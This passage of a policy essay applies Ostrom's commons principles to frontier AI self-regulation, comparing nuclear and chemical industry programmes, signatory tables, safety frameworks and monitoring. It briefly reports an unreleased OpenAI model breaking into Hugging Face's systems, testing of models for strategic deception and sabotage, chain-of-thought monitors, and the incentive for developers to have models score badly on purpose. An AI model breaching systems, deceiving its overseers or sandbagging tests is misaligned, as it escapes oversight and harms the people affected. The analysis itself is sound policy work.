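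Plant owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, requires the owners of every other reactor to help pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, calls these payments retrospective premiums and has examined the financial burden of raising them. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, argues that the law made the owners one another's insurers, and that Three Mile Island made them realize it. He adds that insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO.

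This arrangement addresses the weakness in the five-firm example, where the firms had no reason to restrain one another if most of the harm fell on the public. Shared liability shifts part of the public's loss to the industry, which gives companies a financial reason to care how their competitors behave, even if they don't care about the public. No comparable scheme makes frontier developers pay for one another's accidents.

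The regulator matters too, because INPO has no legal power to punish anyone, unlike FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better after the shutdown. INPO took its complaints about the company's management to the board, and the top executives left.

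INPO's contribution to the industry's improvement is hard to measure. Every company with an operating plant joined, so there are no outsiders to compare with the members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience each year. Devanney thinks INPO's inspectors were far more competent than the government's, but he is a fierce critic of the NRC.

INPO and the regulator still work closely together. They jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries. Such cooperation gives INPO influence, but it also brings the regulator close to the industry it is supposed to oversee.

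### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation after Bhopal. Any effect it had on pollution is easier to measure than INPO's effect on safety, because many chemical firms stayed out and can be compared with members.

In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a comparison of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and there were signs that they did so more slowly. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let firms benefit from the reputation of membership while ignoring the program's codes.

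This kind of comparison could mislead if emissions at the firms that joined were already following a different trend. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for each firm's choice to join. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and weighted emissions by toxicity. Their result was worse for the programme, with membership raising a plant's air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside.

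The same two economists found that members did better on industrial accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the programme helped where companies already had a strong interest in improving. Self-regulation of frontier AI could then work well against the theft of model weights, which hurts the developer directly, but badly against harms to people outside the company.

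During the years these studies cover, firms largely judged their own compliance. The trade association later phased in compulsory outside certification during the mid-2000s. This brought the programme closer to Ostrom's fourth principle, because someone other than the company now checked whether it followed the codes. The emissions data in both studies end before the change, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution. The studies are evidence only about self-regulation without outside checks or penalties.

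### Which industry AI resembles

The nuclear and chemical programmes had a good deal in common. Companies in both industries wrote the rules themselves after an accident had damaged everyone's reputation, and the government let them do it. Principles 3 and 7 therefore cannot explain why the results differed. The main differences were these:

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
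| Who belonged | Every company with an operating nuclear plant | Members of the trade association, with many firms outside |
| Who checked | Visiting teams that included staff from other companies | Largely the firms themselves |
| What a poor performer faced | Embarrassment before its peers, trouble with insurance and perhaps the regulator | No set penalty |
| Who paid for one firm's accident | All reactor owners, once private insurance ran out | Mainly the firm itself, though others' share prices could fall |
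| Government's role | A regulator that licensed each plant and could close it | Ordinary environmental law, separate from the programme |

The two programmes differed most clearly in monitoring and sanctions, which agrees with Cox and colleagues' findings on accountable monitors. But they differed in at least five ways, and two cases cannot show which of these was responsible for the different results. The row on who paid does not match any of Ostrom's principles, but it fits Singleton and Taylor's argument that groups succeed when their members are vulnerable to one another.

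Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a serious enough accident at one of a few leading companies could bring restrictions on all of them. In most other respects it is more like the chemical industry before certification. Developers write their own safety frameworks and do much of the checking themselves, the Frontier Model Forum cannot punish anyone, and no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. The White House Accord's outside auditors would bring AI closer to the nuclear arrangement if companies gave them real access, but the Accord is voluntary.

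AI developers are worse placed than either industry to have their staff inspect one another's work. American power companies in the 1980s were mostly regulated monopolies that each served their own territory, so one could send an engineer to improve another's plant without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected an unreleased Google model would learn what a direct competitor was about to sell. Developers that wanted INPO's kind of inspection would probably have to use inspectors who work for none of them, but who know the technology nearly as well as the staff they inspect.

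## Boundaries: who is bound, and to what

Ostrom's first principle requires that people know who may use the resource and where the resource ends. Both were easy to know in Törbel, where the articles of 1483 settled who belonged and anyone could walk the edge of the pasture.

Those articles listed the members and barred anyone the villagers had not admitted from grazing cows on the pasture. A village therefore limits both membership (who belongs) and access (who can use the resource). An industry club limits only membership. A company that never joins the Frontier Model Forum can still train a frontier model if it has the money, chips and staff.

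Some of the companies could help build a boundary on use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud-computing businesses, and Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, sells most of the chips developers train on. But neither the Forum's mandates nor the Accord's commitments oblige them to turn away a customer that ignores safety, and an agreement to do so could break antitrust law. For now, cost keeps most companies away from the frontier and American export controls on chips hold back some Chinese ones, but neither barrier is a rule that the developers made for themselves.

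### Who has signed what

The table below covers eleven leading developers and five arrangements, two of which appear here for the first time. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Paris call is a declaration on AI safety that governments, companies and civil-society groups signed on 9 November 2026.

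| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | EU code (August 2025) | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
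| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot (China) | No | No | No | No | No |

The lists can still grow. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies and remains open to more. The UK government last added names to the Seoul list in February 2025, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

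Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column. Google and Meta did not join the Paris call, as BetaKit noted, and neither did the American and Chinese governments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord. xAI signed it but does not belong to the Forum, so it does not receive the warnings that members send one another.

The largest gap is in the last three rows. China is partly represented, since the UK government counted the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the original Seoul signatories. DeepSeek also signed a set of safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance drew up in December 2024. But none of the five arrangements gives American developers a way to find out whether DeepSeek keeps its promises, or gives DeepSeek a way to check theirs.

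The arrangements also cover different risks. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum emphasizes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The Paris call adds the loss of human control over a model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the Accord applies to training as well as deployment. A developer can therefore keep one promise while taking a risk covered by another.

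### Three ways to define "frontier"

A boundary on use requires a test for which models it covers. Lawmakers and developers have tried tests based on training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), revenue and measured capability.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model presumably poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI sets its line at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so it knows early which rules will apply. But the number is a poor guide to what the model can do. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that rattled markets in January 2025, grew out of an earlier model called V3. By DeepSeek's account, V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token:

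6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 was much smaller, so R1 would have fallen below both thresholds.

Revenue is an even simpler way to decide who is bound. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. This spares small companies, but it also exempts any laboratory that relies on investors' money and sells little, however capable its models are.

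The Frontier Model Forum defines frontier models by capability. For membership, a general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities. A developer less than a year behind the leaders therefore qualifies. DeepSeek's R1 probably would have qualified in January 2025, because the competing models that were then a year old were GPT-4 and others of its generation. This definition is looser than the Forum's original one from 2023, which covered only models more capable than the best then in existence.

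Capability is closest to what the rules are meant to control, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and by then the developer has already taken some of the risk. A developer that wants to avoid the rules also has a reason to let its model score badly. The Forum's threshold also moves, so a model that could help someone build a weapon drops out of the definition once year-old models overtake it, though it is as dangerous as before. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would limit harm better than a ranking. Compute could still serve as an easy first screen that tells a developer when to start testing.

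### Whether the Standards Authority would cover Meta

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will have to choose among these tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight.

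*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of that report, adds that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments but could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. The Authority would itself set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing, and its founders had not decided who could be a member.

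It isn't clear whether Meta is being left out or doesn't want to join. 李 attributes its likely omission to the vagueness of "frontier". But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and the company thinks each developer should answer for its own products. That fits the Accord Meta signed a few days later, under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Meta does not refuse all cooperation, though. It belongs to the Forum, and it agreed with the Accord's other signatories to meet regularly to set standards.

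Without Meta and the open-source developers, a first round of assessments would mostly cover companies that had volunteered, which are unlikely to be the ones that most need assessing.

### An outsider with an open-weight model

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer outside every arrangement could release one that is nearly as capable as the best closed models. DeepSeek came close to this with R1.

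In the earlier example of a risk allowance, five developers each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the public would accept 2 percent in total. If all five cut their risk to 0.2 percent, the total falls to about 1 percent. An outsider with a 3 percent risk then raises it to about 4 percent, twice the allowance. The members' cuts still help, because the total would be nearly 8 percent without them, but the members can't meet the allowance on their own.

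Outsiders can also weaken members' restraint. In the version of the five-firm game where rushing is worthwhile only if at least two other firms rush, the other four firms still do better by staying careful when one outsider always rushes. With two such outsiders, each of the remaining three does better by rushing too (−2 against −8). The membership table shows three developers with no memberships. How closely the game fits depends on whether these developers compete with members for the same customers, and cheap open-weight models do seem to take some business from closed ones.

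Releasing the weights also makes the boundary much harder to repair. Anyone who downloads the model can use it without the developer's knowledge, and can often train the safeguards away. If the developer later joins the Forum, it cannot recall those copies. To cover them, a rule would have to bind thousands of unknown users rather than a dozen companies.

The delay between the leading models and the open-weight one matters a great deal. If closed models with similar abilities came out nine months earlier, their developers have had nine months to find the software flaws that such a model could exploit and to help others fix them. Outside researchers can also examine open weights more freely than a closed model. These are good reasons not to treat every open release as a disaster, but they apply less to biological weapons because a software patch can't protect people from them.

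Bringing an outside developer into the Forum is difficult because applicants must meet the criteria in *Membership*. They must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling those risks, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. They must also support safety research and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. These conditions protect the members' shared reputation, but they also screen out the developers whose conduct most needs to change. Responsible Care had the opposite problem because it attracted the dirtier chemical firms.

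### Guarding against distillation

Members have begun to work together to defend one boundary on use, the one against adversarial distillation. *Distillation* means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distill their own models. *Adversarial* distillation means distilling someone else's model on a large scale, against the owner's terms of service.

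In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models and identify who was behind them. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the others declined to comment. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its Claude chatbot, and in February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its model's abilities.

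The safety argument against distillation is that the student model picks up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that hostile states could use distilled models in cyberattacks, and that once someone releases one openly, any criminal can misuse it. Distillation also undermines compute thresholds, since a copied model takes less compute to train than an original.

The companies also stand to gain financially. An anonymous source told reporters that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. The three companies have not published evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, though they say the volume of large-scale data requests indicates how much is being attempted.

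This mixture of motives doesn't disqualify the effort. Törbel's villagers kept strangers off the pasture to protect their own cheese, and the pasture survived partly because they did. People who limit their own use need some assurance that outsiders won't take what they leave. Unlike the pasture, though, a model's outputs are a private good, because each company sells its own and can refuse to sell them to a particular customer. The companies are therefore protecting their property as well as the commons, and the commons benefits only as much as the copies would have added to the danger.

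Cases where protecting revenue and protecting safety call for different actions would be more informative. A careful American start-up might distil Claude to make a cheap model with strong safeguards, which would threaten revenue much more than safety. Another developer might release a dangerous model made without distillation, which would threaten safety without breaking anyone's terms of service. If members pursued the start-up and ignored the dangerous model, revenue would be the better explanation. So far information sharing is limited, partly because the companies are unsure what antitrust law lets them tell one another.

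### The barrier to competitors

A tight boundary can also protect incumbents. Suppose membership requires an outside assessment that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. If the large developers also write the tests, they can favor their own models. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority would raise the cost of entry in this way and leave open-source developers with little say in its standards.

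The usual reply is that a capability threshold exempts most small companies, and that a company able to train a frontier model can afford an audit. This is mostly right about cost, though open-weight developers that build strong models cheaply may be an exception. A second reply is that membership blocks nobody until customers, insurers or governments insist on it. Insurers did so in the nuclear industry, but this has not yet happened in frontier AI. The largest developers are also not the only ones writing standards. A separate group with more than 120 members has proposed its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

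A boundary protects the resource only if it burdens outsiders, so any effective boundary will reduce competition somewhat. Whether that loss is fair depends on whether the test tracks danger and who applies it. A published test of dangerous abilities, run by people who don't work for a competitor, would be much harder to abuse than an admissions decision by rivals. The Forum is open to the criticism that rivals could abuse its admissions decisions, because its member firms' fees fund it and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

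### Verdict on principle 1

Frontier AI self-regulation partly meets Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries. Membership is clear, since anyone can look up who belongs to the Forum or signed the Accord, and the Forum has published criteria for joining. But three leading Chinese developers are on neither list, and no arrangement limits who may train a frontier model. Nearly all the successful communities that Cox and colleagues coded also had clear membership, but in a village the members were usually the only people who could reach the resource, whereas in frontier AI non-members can reach it too. The boundary of the resource is also unclear, because developers have not agreed on what counts as a frontier model or which dangers their promises cover.

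## Rules: whether they fit the conditions, and who can change them

Ostrom's second principle is that rules should suit the particular resource and that the burden on each user should match the benefit that user gets. Her third is that most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.

In what Ostrom called *collective choice*, the people who must follow a rule decide on it together, and none of them can change it alone. In Törbel, for example, a villager who wanted to send an extra cow to the summer pasture had to persuade his neighbours to change the quota for everyone. An AI developer that wants a looser limit can rewrite its own safety framework alone, but it has no control over its rivals' frameworks.

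### How a safety framework works

A developer following a safety framework takes four steps when it builds a stronger model. In 2026, OpenAI took all four for the cyberattack abilities of its Astra model.

1. The developer defines a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold is called Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in secure software, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.
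2. The developer tests the model. In early August, OpenAI's preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By 1 September further tests had convinced the company that it had, as it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
3. The developer adds the safeguards that the threshold calls for. For Astra these included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights and extra monitoring.
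4. The developer decides whether to release the model or hold it back. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, then released the model with stronger safeguards in September.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own leaders make the final decision.

Capability thresholds suit the resource fairly well, because safeguards tighten as models become more dangerous. OpenAI also restricted Astra before its tests were conclusive, which is sensible when a wrong guess could do serious harm. But the frameworks go out of date quickly. By August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Safeguards that start at release also come too late for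 accidents like the one a month earlier, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Two frameworks can also define the same danger differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold, as written in April 2025, if it gives them meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It crosses Anthropic's if it significantly helps them make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model that helped a student make a small amount of a known poison might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Each company also judges for itself how much help is "meaningful" or "significant".

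The Seoul commitments ask each developer to set its own level at which a risk becomes intolerable, with input from others, such as its home government, where appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on thresholds is only advice, so its members choose their own.

### Who pays for caution

Törbel's cattle owners repaired paths in proportion to the number of animals they sent up to the mountain pasture. AI developers have no comparable link between what they gain from the shared resource and what they spend to protect it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. If that overhead applied to everything a company ran, the company could do about a sixth less work with the same chips.

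A rival that skipped the monitoring would lose nothing, and it would still benefit if OpenAI's caution prevented an accident that would have hurt the whole industry's reputation. The most careful developer bears the largest burden, whatever its market share. This is a bad sign, because matching benefits to contributions was one of the clearest differences between successful and failed communities in Cox and colleagues' review. A levy on training compute that paid for shared safety testing would come closer to Törbel's arrangement.

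### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

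OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's safeguards then prevent less harm. How far this is true depends on the harm. A criminal who can already plan a cyberattack with a rival's model gains little from a second model of the same strength. But each model that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger. If two such models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total risk from 1 percent to 1.99 percent, so OpenAI's caution is still almost as valuable as it was before the rival's release.

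Critics feared a race to the bottom. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent one, but it sets a low minimum. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could let the whole industry weaken its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter. If the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise did not depend on what anyone else did, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls it a binary trigger.

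Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the trigger. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to let outside experts review its risk reports.

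Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said careful companies would also no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the lack of agreement about federal AI rules.

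This argument is strongest when the careful company is one of several near the frontier. If Anthropic stopped and four rivals carried on, the next dangerous model would arrive almost as soon, from a company that might handle it worse. The argument is weaker for a company in the lead, whose pause could delay that model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the old promises, so breaking them made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another in future. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. He also noted that the original policy had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and that lawmakers in California and New York later took up the idea. That is evidence that one company's promise can make a difference. But the rivals copied the practice of having a framework,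 which is much easier than stopping development.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* publicly records the original wording of each safety goal that the company has completed or substantially modified. One goal, on finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, was due in January 2027, and the company reported completing it in October 2026. This record makes it hard for Anthropic to weaken a goal quietly, but it gives nobody outside the company a say in the goals.

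### Conditional cooperation or a way out

Both changes resemble what Ostrom found in the villages she studied, where people kept to the rules as long as most of their neighbours did. She considered it unusual for people to promise to cooperate whatever others do, and thought a user who kept such a promise might be exploited. Anthropic's original pledge did not depend on what other companies did, so it was a stronger commitment than any villager in Törbel had to make.

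The resemblance is weaker in the details, starting with how many defectors release a firm from its promise. Ostrom's villagers gave up when too many others cheated, while one rival can be enough under either company's policy. In the version of the five-firm game where the group can survive one hasty firm but not two, a firm that uses its clause after the first breach becomes the second hasty firm. The other three then do better by rushing too, so the clause can turn a breach the group could have survived into a general race. A clause that reacts to one rival would make more sense if a single careless company could take most of the customers.

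OpenAI's clause is triggered by a rival's missing safeguards, which is close to punishing a breach. If The Indian Express's summary captures the whole of Anthropic's condition, a rival's capability is enough to trigger it, even if the rival was careful. That makes it a rule about keeping up with competitors, which would apply even if no company broke the rules.

OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the condition has been met. It has promised to confirm and announce its adjustment, so outsiders could at least dispute it. A villager who claimed that everyone else was overgrazing, by contrast, had to say so to people who could look at the pasture.

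Both companies have since behaved better than you would expect from the clauses. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same, which is hard to explain if the clauses were only an excuse to race. But both pauses came after serious incidents, a pause on general release need not stop training or internal use, and each company can end its pause whenever it likes.

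The clauses are best understood as conditional cooperation without the agreement it should depend on. Developers have said when they would stop being careful but have not agreed on what they would all do if everyone stayed careful.

### A common limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such an agreement on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would choose a limit on how capable their models may become and a safety milestone that they must reach before anyone exceeds that limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit. In September, Pachocki had expressed hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, according to The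 Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

He wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(*p*), assuming the usual natural logarithm. A lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37 percent.

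| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code | Typical probability of the right token | Model or ability at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, with fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, with useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.819 | 44% | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An OpenAI model that began to produce major new results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further large gains, which Pachocki expects but cannot specify |

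This fits the conditions of AI development better than most thresholds. Developers can follow the score during training, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model has them. Unlike a limit on compute, the score also reflects improvements that get more out of the same chips. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of such improvements as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring.

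The perplexity score has a serious gap because it covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training in reasoning adds a great deal of ability without improving the score. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed GPT-5.2, which is far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity.

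Comparing companies is also hard because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The test in the table uses OpenAI's internal code, which rivals do not normally have. A developer could train on less code and get a worse score without making its model much weaker at biology. An independent body could keep a secret test set with several kinds of text and report the score per byte instead of per token, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested.

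A common limit would restrain the leader first. If the limit were 0.70, OpenAI would reach it while Microsoft was still catching up, so OpenAI could lose its lead under the rule it is proposing. That makes the proposal more credible than a demand that others stop. But a company that is especially good at reasoning training would keep that advantage.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea and linked it to the standards companies had promised to develop under the White House Accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Microsoft went furthest among the rivals. With OpenAI's permission, it ran the same test, published its score and promised to keep reporting its progress. Suleyman endorsed the transparency, but that does not amount to accepting a limit. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is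 accurate, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a measure meant to warn of new abilities.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called for the whole industry to change course at about the same time, but he did not commit Meta to a limit in the statements quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He suggests that securities law may be the reason, because the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

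If developers agreed on a number, it would apparently be the first limit on capability that they had chosen together. The Seoul signatories agreed only that each would have limits. But Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also leaves open how anyone would measure the safety milestone or verify that developers had reached it. If OpenAI supplied the test, the limit and the milestone, and the other developers only signed, they would have consented to a rule without gaining any means of changing it. The planned Standards Authority might give them a way to change it.

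### Who counts as affected

Ostrom referred to the people "affected by" the rules. In Törbel this caused little difficulty because the cattle owners both followed the grazing rules and suffered if the pasture failed. In AI, developers follow the rules, their employees carry them out, customers live with the results, and the public bears much of the risk.

On the narrowest reading, only the companies can change the rules. They have the technical knowledge, and a small group can reach agreement quickly. But a fair vote among them can produce a bad rule. In the five-firm example, all five would vote for haste if most of the harm fell on the public. Adding the public to the vote could change the result.

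Employees have a good claim to help change the rules because they are often the first to see that a rule isn't working. They can now argue inside the company, speak publicly or leave. Pachocki signed a letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development, but few employees have his influence. Customers can switch to another company, but this rewards only the safety they can see, and they may prefer a more capable model to a safer one.

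The public is too large to attend meetings, so it would need representatives. Developers could give outsiders seats on the body that sets the thresholds, or publish proposed changes and answer objections before adopting them. Either would slow decisions in a field where rules already go out of date within a few years. The stronger alternative is legislation. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that after Wang's warning, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, takes a milder position and proposes principles for AI legislation. Legislation would give voters a say, but the state would be making the rules for the industry.

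### Verdict on principle 2

Frontier developers partly meet the principle that rules should fit local conditions and share burdens fairly. The leading companies use capability thresholds and have revised them as models improved, but they can't yet measure the danger well enough to know whether the thresholds are set at the right level. They don't meet the fairness part of the principle, because no arrangement links what a developer gains to what it spends on safety.

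### Verdict on principle 3

The principle that those affected by the rules can help change them is also partly met, but only just. Developers helped shape the commitments they signed, and the Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But each company sets the most important limits in its own framework, and its rivals have no vote on them. If "those affected" includes employees, customers and the public, the principle is not met, because none of them has a right to help change the rules.

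## Monitoring: who watches the developers, and to whom they answer

A limit on capability would restrain developers only if each could find out whether the others were keeping to it. Ostrom's fourth principle, monitoring, covers both whether users follow the rules and what condition the resource is in. In Törbel, this meant counting each family's cows and looking at the grass. In frontier AI, monitoring the users means checking whether each company tests, secures and restrains its models as it promised, and monitoring the resource means finding out how dangerous the models have become and how fast they are improving.

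The monitors must also be users or answer to the users, as they did in nearly all the successful communities that Cox and colleagues examined. In frontier AI, the users are the developers. For a monitor to answer to them, its findings about one developer must reach the others, and the developers must be able to replace a monitor that does the job badly.

### Why developers are harder to watch than farmers

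Villagers did most of their monitoring with little extra effort. An irrigator waiting for his turn could watch his neighbour's gate without learning any secrets, because the canal was in plain view.

A developer's rivals see only the models it releases, but its riskiest work may happen months before release, on computers closed to outsiders. Inspectors often need to examine the same information that competitors would most like to have.

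Monitors also have far too much to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a single incident at OpenAI. The investigators were two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

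### What developers publish about themselves

The least independent form of monitoring is the *system card*, in which a developer describes a model's test results and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, OpenAI judged that neither of the models covered had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which the company had written itself, so it kept its existing safeguards.

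Some system cards include work by outside groups. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. *Scheming research* lists the results among Apollo's system-card contributions. But the developer still decides whom to invite and what to include in the card.

A system card also contains little information about models that the company hasn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later put the figure at about 2, and explained that its estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. The difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.3 to 3), but readers of the card would have missed a larger one too.

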